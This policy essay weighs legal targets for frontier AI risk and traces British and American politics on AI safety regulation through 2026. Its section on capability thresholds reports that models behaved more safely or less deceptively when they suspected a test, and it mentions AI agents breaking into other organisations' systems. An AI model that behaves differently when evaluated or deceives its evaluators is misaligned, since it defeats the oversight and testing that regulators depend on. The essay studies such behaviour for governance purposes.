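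*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) suggests similar wording for AI, such as "no more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. No AI developer had explicitly set itself such a limit when the framework appeared.

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes that government cap the existential risk from each company, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI, at a level such as 1 per cent a month. If three companies each ran that risk, the chance of a catastrophe within 18 months would be about 42 per cent. The paper calls the limit "enormously high" by the standards of aviation, but says companies might find even this extremely difficult to meet while AI was speeding up its own development.

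### A risk budget, worked through

In an invented example, Parliament accepts a 1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe over the next 20 years. If the risk is the same every year, the yearly limit p satisfies 1 − (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.01, so p is about 0.05 per cent. Five frontier developers share this limit equally, which allows each a risk of 0.01 per cent a year, or 1 in 10,000.

Sharing out the budget is already awkward, because if a sixth company enters the market, the other five must each cut their risk by a sixth to make room.

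Checking that developers stay within the limit is far harder. A developer with a yearly risk p of causing a catastrophe has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of getting through n years without one. To be 95 per cent confident that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, a regulator needs a clean record of about 3/p, or 30,000, developer-years, because more dangerous developers would have less than a 5 per cent chance of going that long without a catastrophe. Five developers would take 6,000 years to build up that record.

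Over the budget's 20 years, the developers would accumulate only 100 developer-years. If no catastrophe occurred, the regulator could conclude only that each developer's yearly risk was probably below 3 per cent, which is 300 times the limit. A catastrophe would be strong evidence that a developer had exceeded the limit, but by then the policy would have failed. Parliament could legislate for this target, but nobody could check compliance by counting catastrophes.

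Nuclear regulators can set very low limits on the chance of an accident without waiting thousands of years to see whether reactors meet them. Engineers break an accident down into smaller failures, such as a stuck valve or a power cut, estimate how often each one happens, and combine the probabilities. The American Reactor Safety Study did this on a large scale in 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method fits AI poorly because it assumes engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail. People use general-purpose models in open-ended settings, and a model's mistakes can look like correct answers. Ziosi and colleagues add that researchers have no relevant historical data on loss of control.

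The alternative is to ask experts for estimates. The AI Futures Project wants several outside assessors to work inside each company and forecast its risk for the coming period. The government would compare a weighted average of their forecasts with the cap.

The assessors could disagree enough to make the cap useless. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models how growing computing power affects agreements to restrain AI, uses two illustrative figures for the chance of catastrophe during 18 months of development at full speed, 75 per cent and 25 per cent. Spread evenly over three companies, the higher figure is about 2.6 per cent a month each and the lower about 0.5 per cent. Under a 1 per cent cap, an assessor who believed the higher figure would order a company to slow down, while one who believed the lower would let it continue.

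The AI Futures Project admits that companies would press assessors for low estimates, and that a government could misuse such a subjective system against a company it disliked. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that risk estimates inform major decisions but not determine them until they become more reliable. This still seems right, because ministers can use an estimate to decide what to investigate, but it is too uncertain to be the sole basis for ruling that a company has broken the law.

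### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold applies when a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a weapon. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, explains that such thresholds are attractive because capabilities are easier to measure than risk and are a better guide to risk than the amount of computing power used in training.

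But each company measures something different. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the leading companies' rules on cyberattacks. OpenAI's threshold depends on what a model can do and Google DeepMind's on how much extra harm it would cause, so the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026.

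Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum under which stricter safeguards would start once a model could complete, even occasionally, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, while earlier models never did. With so few attempts, a score of 2 out of 10 is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 3 to 56 per cent. Models also do better when testers let them use more computing power, so a law would have to fix that amount too.

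This minimum was already out of date when Anterola and colleagues published it in July 2026, because both models had come out in April. They propose higher levels for more advanced abilities, but those will go out of date too. Cybench, an older cyber test, is of little use for comparing the best models because they already solve about 93 per cent of it. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to defend any number.

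A fixed limit would also be harder to enforce if models behaved more safely when they suspected a test. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks, including the control of simulated robots. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, it acted unsafely in 24 per cent of cases, compared with 39 per cent otherwise. Under a legal limit of 30 per cent, the model would pass only when it suspected a test. The difference may have other causes, though, and *SayDo* did not find that such suspicions affected results systematically.

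An experiment by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research is better evidence of cause and effect. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that a model in the experiment behaved deceptively more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about whether it was in a test. Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave worse in a test because it has worked out that its actions have no real consequences.

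Developers could also exploit a checklist of thresholds. Suppose a law requires an average safety score of at least 60 on each of two tests. One model scores 100 and 40, and another scores 40 and 100, so both fail. If the developer sends half of its users' requests to each, the combined service averages 70 on both tests and passes, although neither model has improved. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*. A regulator can prevent this by testing each model separately, but only if it has access to the models behind the service.

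These thresholds can still show when a company needs stronger safeguards or an audit, but they make a poor budget because capabilities do not add up as emissions do. Two models that are each halfway to a threshold are not equivalent to one that crosses it. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes ceilings on how independently an AI system can act and likens them to emission standards, but these ceilings are also more like a limit on each product than a national total.

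### Incident rates

Governments could instead set a target for serious incidents, such as a maximum number per year. Officials will be able to count the incidents reported under the new American state laws.

But a developer can meet the target by noticing or reporting fewer incidents, while better monitoring would make the figures look worse. Cybercrime shows how much an inventory can depend on reporting. Anterola and colleagues cite $16.6 billion of losses reported to the FBI in 2024 and a worldwide estimate of about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The two figures cover different areas and types of loss, so under-reporting explains only part of the gap. Even with perfect figures, officials would have to decide how much of the damage AI had caused.

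A fall in minor incidents might also be weak evidence that the risk of a catastrophe has fallen. A statutory body could publish incident rates and inspect a random sample of developers for unreported incidents, as engineers rechecked pollution readings in Gujarat. It would be unwise to give ministers or companies a target for reducing those rates until the inspections showed that the reports were reliable.

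### A cap on training compute

Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is AI's closest equivalent to carbon emissions. It can be measured in a single unit and added together, and it requires large data centres that are hard to hide.

Training compute is much less closely linked to harm than carbon emissions are. As developers find more efficient methods, they can train a more dangerous model with the same amount of computing power, as if a tonne of carbon dioxide caused more warming each year than the year before. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports a consultation in which 25 of the 45 participants called training compute an imperfect guide to risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* proposes using it only as a first filter, to pick out models that need a closer look.

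Compute also grows too fast for anyone to sensibly set a cap twelve years ahead. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites an estimate that the amount used to train models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Twelve years at that rate would multiply it by about 17 million.

A limit on how companies divide their computing power would go out of date more slowly. The AI Futures Project suggests that at least 70 per cent might go to serving customers and 25 per cent to safety research, which would leave 5 per cent for making models more capable. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from other research, so the group would make companies publish the safety work, which would remove much of the reason to pass off other research as safety work. But such a rule fixes the pace of development and lets the risk vary, as Gan points out, so a company could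 comply fully and still build something dangerous.

### Targets for the process

The remaining option is to set targets for the oversight itself, such as the share of frontier models that auditors examine before release. If developers released 20 models in a year and auditors had examined 15 of them beforehand, the share would be 75 per cent. Anyone with a register of models and audits could check that figure. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed would probably approve, because the statement they agreed with most, out of 98, was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds.

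This kind of target also suits a body that monitors governments. Ministers cannot control whether a model behaves unexpectedly, but they decide how many inspectors a regulator has and whether it licenses enough auditors. If a quarter of models went unaudited because of a staff shortage, the body could report this to Parliament, and ministers would find it hard to blame anyone else.

The target's weakness is that an audit does not make a model safe. Ministers could reach 100 per cent with shallow audits, so the target would have to specify a minimum depth, such as Brundage and colleagues' second assurance level. It should also cover models that companies use only internally, because otherwise a developer could keep its most dangerous model out of the count by not releasing it. A second target could cover how many of the auditors' serious findings developers fix within three months.

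| Possible target | One unit | Agreed inventory | Slow change | Link to catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on catastrophic risk | Yes, a probability | No, only estimates | No | Direct |
| Capability thresholds | No, each test has its own | Partial | No | Plausible but uncertain |
| Incident rate | Only if the law defines an incident | Not yet | Uncertain | Weak |
| Cap on training compute | Yes, operations | Feasible | No | Weak, and changing |
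| Share of models audited | Yes, a percentage | Yes, with a register | Yes | Indirect |

No candidate meets all four conditions. Audit coverage is the best one to put into law first, because its only failing is a weak link to harm, which research could strengthen. A risk ceiling would measure what people care about, but it depends on methods that do not exist yet.

### Who should choose the acceptable level of risk

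The Commons committee that wants a British AI regulator thinks ministers should decide how much risk society accepts. AISI would supply the technical evidence and the regulator would enforce the ministers' decision, according to SCL, a British society for technology law. The committee also found that British safeguards lack definitions of unacceptable harm, among other gaps.

This division is sensible because how much danger the public should live with is a political question. Experts seem wary of leaving the choice to any single group. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents to Schuett and colleagues' survey gave an average of −1.43 to the idea that AI companies alone should set thresholds, and −0.42 to the idea that governments alone should.

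Ministers will be reluctant to say how much risk is acceptable, because opponents will quote any minister who accepts a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe in their campaigns. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that there are no widely agreed criteria for when a risk becomes intolerable, so ministers could always say that the science was not ready. But without a public decision, companies decide how much risk is acceptable whenever they judge which safeguards are good enough. Ziosi and colleagues warn that some developers judge a new model by how much risk it adds compared with rivals' models, so each increase can look small while the total keeps rising.

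Ministers could set two limits, as the nuclear regulator does, with one level of risk that is never acceptable and a much lower one that needs no further action. Between the two, developers would have to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable. Two limits may be easier to defend than one because assessors whose estimates differed by a factor of five would often still place a company in the same band.

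The statutory body could recommend both levels and publish its reasons. Ministers would have to explain any departure from the advice, and Parliament would vote, as it does on carbon budgets.

### Would the numbers soon be obsolete?

Critics of fixed targets say that a number written into law will soon be wrong, and the history of cyber tests supports them. A law passed in 2025 that relied on the Cybench test would have needed replacing within about a year, and Parliament rarely returns to a subject that quickly.

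The act should set the procedure and leave the numbers to regulations, which ministers can change with Parliament's approval. It would specify who gives advice, what ministers must consider, when they must decide and when the next review is due. A court can enforce a deadline without expertise in AI. Jackson and colleagues call for institutions that can keep models of AI risk up to date, and a statutory body with a permanent staff could do that work between reviews.

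Flexible numbers are also easier to weaken. A later government could raise every limit, without amending the act, until the limits had no effect. The act could make this harder by allowing ministers to tighten a limit quickly but requiring the body's published advice and a vote in both Houses before they relaxed one. The FRONTIER Act does roughly the opposite with its computing threshold, which officials could raise but not lower. An act should also keep the old limit in force until a new one replaces it, because otherwise ministers could end the system by missing a review.

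### A budget cycle for AI

The seventh carbon budget became law 16 months after the Climate Change Committee gave its advice. An AI limit that took that long could be out of date when it took effect. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, AI takes 18 months to go from automating all software engineering to outperforming top human experts at almost everything.

Different parts of the system could therefore run at different speeds. One possible arrangement is as follows.

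| What the law fixes | Who sets it | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to audit every frontier model, phased in over several years | Parliament, in the act | Only by a new act |
| Acceptable levels of risk | Ministers, with a vote in Parliament | Every five years |
| Capability thresholds and audit depth | Ministers, on the body's advice | Every two years |
| Individual tests | The statutory body | Every six months, or sooner if models master one |

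In the two-year cycle, the body might publish its advice in January, ministers might lay regulations by April, and the new thresholds could take effect in July. The body would report on progress each year, and ministers would have two months to reply. A serious incident, or a model that crossed the highest threshold, would trigger an early review.

The act can set targets for audit coverage much further ahead than it can set the thresholds, because a percentage does not go out of date when models improve. It could require audits of half of frontier models in the second year after it passed, 80 per cent in the fourth and all from the sixth. Companies and auditors would then know how much capacity to build, and at least one general election would probably fall before the last deadline.

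Ministers setting AI safety thresholds on a two-year cycle would usually still be in office when the thresholds applied, unlike ministers setting a carbon budget. They could not escape the blame for weak thresholds, but they would feel pressure from industry straight away and might choose weaker ones for that reason.

An AI safety budget should not let developers save unused risk for a later year the way carbon budgets let governments save unused emissions. Governments can measure their emissions, but a developer that got through a year without a disaster might have been either careful or lucky.

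### The limits of a national target

Most frontier developers are outside Britain. If British law could control only one of the five developers in the invented risk budget, even cutting that developer's risk to zero would lower the total only from 0.05 to 0.04 per cent a year. People in Britain would still face the remaining risk, so a British minister could not honestly promise to keep the total below a limit.

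Climate policy has a similar problem, because Britain cannot stop global warming by itself. The Climate Change Act therefore sets targets only for emissions that British ministers can influence. An AI act could likewise set targets for audits of models that companies sell or use in Britain, for AISI's testing and for how quickly ministers respond to warnings.

The United States has far more control over developers, but it is competing with China. The AI Futures Project would set the American risk limit at the level the country could achieve by acting alone. It would tighten the limit if China regulated its own companies and relax it if China sped up. This may be realistic, but a company could not rely on a limit that depended on the Chinese government's decisions.

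In Gan's model, a safety limit can conflict with keeping a lead over a rival. A government promises to keep the monthly risk close to 1 per cent and to delay development by no more than 12 months, so that no rival overtakes it. In his scenario, the most advanced model would be about 57 times too dangerous without further safety research. Making it safe enough would take at least 17 months, even if a company devoted all its computing power to safety, and the whole process must take no more than 30 months. If safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as he assumes, no policy could keep both promises. His inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements, and nobody knows how productive the research would be. A government that found out too late would have to break one promise, and fear of the rival would push it towards abandoning the limit on risk.

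An international agreement could reduce that fear. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. The Commons committee wants ministers to publish their aims for the presidency within three months and to assess the options for a treaty, without delaying safeguards at home.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* describes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which countries would pause AI development when their safety institutes judged the risk unacceptable. Such a treaty would cover more developers than any national law. Its members would still have to agree on what "unacceptable" meant and trust that other governments had not told their institutes what to find.

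## Does support for an AI safety body cross party lines today?

Politicians from most British parties and from both main American ones want outsiders to check frontier AI developers, but neither country has passed a national law requiring it. Labour has not passed the AI law it promised in 2024, Donald Trump opposes binding rules, and the Conservatives and Reform UK do not appear to have said what they would do in office.

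### A promise that lapsed without a change of party

In October 2023, days before hosting the first international summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak said that Britain would not "rush to regulate". He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The AI Safety Institute was meant to supply that understanding. By February 2024 his ministers accepted that every country would eventually need legislation, so the two main parties disagreed more about when to legislate than whether to.

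Before the 2024 election, Labour promised to move faster, and Peter Kyle said the party would write the voluntary codes for frontier AI into law and make developers release their safety data. The manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as the Liberal Democrat MP Sarah Olney recalled in PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill* (2025). In November 2024 Kyle, by then technology secretary, told a conference that the bill would also make the Institute a separate body at arm's length from ministers.

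The bill never appeared. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed it partly to align with the Trump administration, and in June that they wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright. Kyle had promised in July 2024 to start a consultation "shortly". Fourteen months later, Olney complained that it had still not begun and called on his successor, Liz Kendall, to give AISI a statutory basis and regulatory powers.

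The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's plans for the parliamentary session, contained 37 bills. It did not mention further AI regulation, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The Regulating for Growth Bill would instead let businesses test AI products under temporarily relaxed rules, in schemes known as sandboxes. This would give sandboxes the statutory footing that AISI still lacked. The same speech promised an independent regulator for police use of facial recognition, so ministers did not object to new regulators as such.

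Labour's left blames the technology industry for the retreat. Hansen argues in *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI* that Keir Starmer's government dropped the manifesto pledge for a light-touch policy that suited American companies, and formalised that policy in a technology deal with Trump. The evidence that the industry influenced the government is circumstantial, but the Guardian's report is consistent with the government wanting to please Washington.

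The Labour government failed to keep a promise its own party had made, whereas theories about binding a successor usually concern a hostile one. Labour could promise a law in opposition without making trade-offs, but in office it had to weigh the law against American goodwill and economic growth. Ministers who changed their minds had no act to break or repeal, so they only had to keep postponing a bill.

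The policy did not change at first when Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. In a Lords exchange on 16 July, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister said the government would legislate "where we need to" and preferred "context-specific regulation". One peer raised AISI's lack of powers, and the minister responded by praising its advice. Under context-specific regulation, each existing regulator deals with AI in its own field. A medicines regulator can check a diagnostic tool, for example, but no regulator is responsible for the company that trained the model inside it.

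### Burnham's change of mind

The Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, wrote that AI seemed a "largely peripheral" issue for Burnham when he took office. Over the summer, several developers disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* says the bill would define superintelligence by its effects, as AI capable of seriously damaging Britain's security.

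Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support Sobel's bill and seek an international agreement. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that they included Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians, 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. John McDonnell, from the left of the Labour Party, signed alongside the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith. The range is impressive, but the signatories make up only about 5 per cent of the two Houses. Many had also left office and no longer had to defend a government's policy.

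The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Sobel had introduced it under the ten minute rule, so it had almost no chance without government support.

Ministers had begun to sound more worried by then. LBC's *Haigh warns of ‘huge risk’ from AI* reports that Louise Haigh, effectively Burnham's deputy, told a trade union conference that there were "huge risks to our national security and society" without the right safeguards. But Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, still saw no need for a new law and said he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He told an audience at Labour's autumn conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

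In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) quotes the lawyer John Buyers, who thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that copies protected work without permission risks a lawsuit from the owners, but the law does not forbid training a model. Copyright law has even less effect on a model that a company trains in California and sells in Britain. Getty Images dropped the training claim in its lawsuit against Stability AI because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

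Burnham preferred to act abroad. At the UN General Assembly in September, he offered Britain as an "honest broker" that would use its G20 presidency to agree one set of principles for frontier AI. A few hours earlier, Trump had told the same meeting that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control". More than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, had already backed a similar plan led by Norway and Finland, but Burnham did not sign it. In *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, Hughes reports criticism from Darren Jones, a former Labour cabinet minister, who thought AISI's special access to American models was partly why the government wanted to stay close to Washington. AISI's success may therefore have made ministers more cautious about regulating the companies it tests.

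At home, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that his plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

A clause that the government added to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October may go further. According to an opinion article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalise those that refused. The bill could cover a developer if, for instance, an energy company relied on its model. These would be the strongest British powers over frontier developers so far, but ministers would hold them, rather than an independent body.

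Smith mainly objected that the government had tabled the clause so late that Parliament had almost no time to examine it. She also warned that stricter rules could hold back more model releases, citing research which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. Businesses might then wait longer for tools that they also need to fix security flaws.

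### The statement of 30 November

Burnham made his clearest commitment while speaking to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of Commons committees. He was responding to a cyberattack that had disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions and to the warning AISI's directors had sent him the day before. He told the MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

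He proposed four principles, transcribed in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, perhaps from inside the companies. Developers should keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them. The third principle is close to an audit, though it leaves open who would choose the experts and what would happen if they found a problem.

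Liam Byrne, whose committee had proposed a separate AI regulator twelve days earlier, asked whether the companies would cooperate. He pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an evaluator's report. Burnham answered that people in the leading companies had told him intervention was needed.

10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI and seek a "Manchester Compact" with other G20 countries. AISI is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. But Burnham only asked companies to be transparent, and offered them AISI's help with evaluations. The only bill he promised to pass was the cyber bill, and the announcement did not include a separate regulator or a statute for AISI.

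These plans depend heavily on Burnham, because a prime minister can create or close a cabinet committee without a vote. The compact would also have to survive until the summit in November 2027. Burnham admitted that he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the cabinet, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. He also credited Sunak, a Conservative, with founding AISI, which makes it easier for Conservatives to support the institute but does not commit them to anything.

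The government stayed worried into December. Within days of Burnham's statement, Narayan advised people to open a second bank account in case of further attacks.

### The other British parties

No British party appears to have published a full design for an AI safety body. The table separates official positions from the views of individual politicians.

| Party | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
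| Labour government | International principles, new powers in the cyber bill, no bill on frontier AI |
| Conservatives | No clear party position; some MPs and peers want stronger rules |
| Reform UK | No clear party position |
| Liberal Democrats | Some politicians want a ban on superintelligence; Olney wants AISI to have a statute and regulatory powers |
| Plaid Cymru | Its MP Ben Lake wants binding rules for the most powerful systems |
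| Scottish National Party | Some politicians signed the September letter |

On 19 November, Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake opened a debate on regulating advanced AI, the first on the subject in the Commons chamber according to Davies (2026) in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*. Lake welcomed Burnham's commitment to an international agreement, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*, but his party has only a handful of MPs.

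The best evidence of wider agreement comes from the committee that proposed a regulator. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats as members. None belongs to Reform, and committee members cannot commit their parties.

The Conservatives and Reform have not taken positions, and theirs matter most because either party could lead the next government. The Conservatives could support or oppose a safety body. They founded AISI, and Lord Holmes, one of their peers, wrote the bill for an AI Authority. But the party now wants to abolish the Climate Change Committee and two environmental regulators, so it would find it awkward to campaign for a new public body. Reform has promised to repeal regulations and would probably be harder to persuade. Neither party has much reason to take a position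 yet, since Labour has not introduced a bill.

### Trump, Congress and the states

In America, an AI safety policy did end when the other party took power. Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government when they trained very large models and to share the results of their safety tests. The Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the order, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, without needing a vote in Congress.

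Republicans were much less united when their leaders tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed, by one vote, a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors objected. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with her colleague Ted Cruz, then abandoned the deal and proposed removing the moratorium. On 1 July the Senate adopted her proposal by 99 votes to 1.

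That margin overstates the agreement. Cruz had led the campaign for the moratorium but voted to remove it once he knew he had lost. Many senators wanted to protect state laws on children's safety or musicians' voices and had no view on audits. A senator could also oppose the moratorium without wanting a federal regulator. The vote does show that Republicans will defy their leaders to protect state powers, which may help the audit law in Illinois. But in December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

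Trump became more hostile to regulation in 2026. He dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax", and in September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). His main concern is that regulation would cause American companies to lose ground to Chinese ones.

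Later that month, though, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. He therefore seems willing to accept outside checks as long as no law requires them. Any of the companies or a president could easily abandon the accord.

The coalition letter to the Senate in ARI (2026) directly challenged that approach. Twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of both parties on 16 September, after the summer's incidents. They asked for safety standards that government would set and enforce, a federal law that left states free to go further, and auditing that was "both mandatory and conducted independently". The conservative Institute for Family Studies signed, as did progressive groups such as Public Citizen. Most of the other signatories work on consumer protection, democracy or AI safety, so the letter is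 better evidence of agreement among campaigners than among voters or legislators.

### What the November elections changed

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, so supporters of binding rules will decide which bills get hearings, though Trump will keep his veto until January 2029.

The result could also make AI safety more partisan. In *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, Landes reports that Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development, a cabinet-level Department of AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Republicans who support yearly audits may not want to be associated with those demands. A law that passes with only Democratic votes would also be an obvious target for the next Republican Congress, especially under a Republican president.

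Voters did express some opposition to the AI industry directly. Landes reports that there were about 45 local ballot measures on data centres and that voters passed about 33 restrictive ones. Voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. A politician could respond to those worries by moving a data centre or changing who pays for its power, without auditing any model.

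### What voters tell pollsters

In April and May 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults whether they would rather keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. Eighty-eight per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans chose the rules, a small gap for an American political question. In the same poll, 72 per cent wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety.

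A YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults in January 2025 found that 87 per cent would support a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and that 60 per cent would ban AI more intelligent than humans. ControlAI, which campaigns for such laws, commissioned the poll. The first question also mentioned no drawback, and few people would oppose a safety requirement when given nothing to weigh against it.

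Gallup's question is more informative because it mentioned a downside, slower development, though this is abstract. People might answer differently if asked about higher prices or waiting a year for a better medical tool. A minister thinking of dropping a bill would want to know whether people would change their vote over AI, but neither poll covered this. Both polls also took place more than a year before the incidents of 2026, so they cannot show whether those incidents changed anyone's mind.

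### Has anyone had to pay for it yet?

The broad agreement may exist because it has required almost no sacrifice from politicians. MPs can sign a letter or endorse a principle without closing a data centre or losing access to a model. British parties agreed on climate policy in 2008 under similar conditions, and that agreement broke down as the expensive decisions came closer.

Britain's record since 2024 fits this explanation. Labour supported binding rules until they threatened its relations with Washington. Burnham supports a global agreement, but he did not join the one available. The government is also forming partnerships with AI companies, which give it more reason to keep them happy and avoid fining them. Nation.Cymru's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will put up to £200 million into a new British biosecurity laboratory, alongside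 £100 million from the government.

In American states, too, support seems to weaken where the leading AI developers have most to lose and most influence. Legislators in Illinois, where none of these companies has its headquarters, passed compulsory audits with only five votes against. California, where most of them are based, made its assessments voluntary after technology trade associations opposed a stronger bill. Other differences between the two states may also have played a part.

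A more hopeful explanation is that the incidents have given politicians a reason to accept those costs. Burnham paid little attention to AI in July but was ready to chair a committee on it by the end of November. His government had done neither before the summer, but it found more money for AISI and asked Parliament for new powers. A shock can also lead to a lasting law. The 2022 mini-budget led Labour to give the Office for Budget Responsibility new powers two years later.

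But politicians reacted to the incidents differently. Burnham became more cautious, Trump called the warnings a hoax, and some Democrats went from supporting audits to supporting an outright ban. In the United States, the incidents may have strengthened Democrats' support for regulation and left the parties further apart. It is also unclear how long the effect will last. If the attacks stopped for a year, a prime minister who had already been persuaded might need persuading again.

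On the evidence so far, the incidents have made governments pay more attention, but no national party has made a serious sacrifice for AI safety. In Britain, the next King's Speech will be a good test. The committee wants it to include an AI Safety and Security Bill, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Labour would have to decide whether to risk a dispute with Washington, and the Conservatives and Reform would have to vote on the bill.
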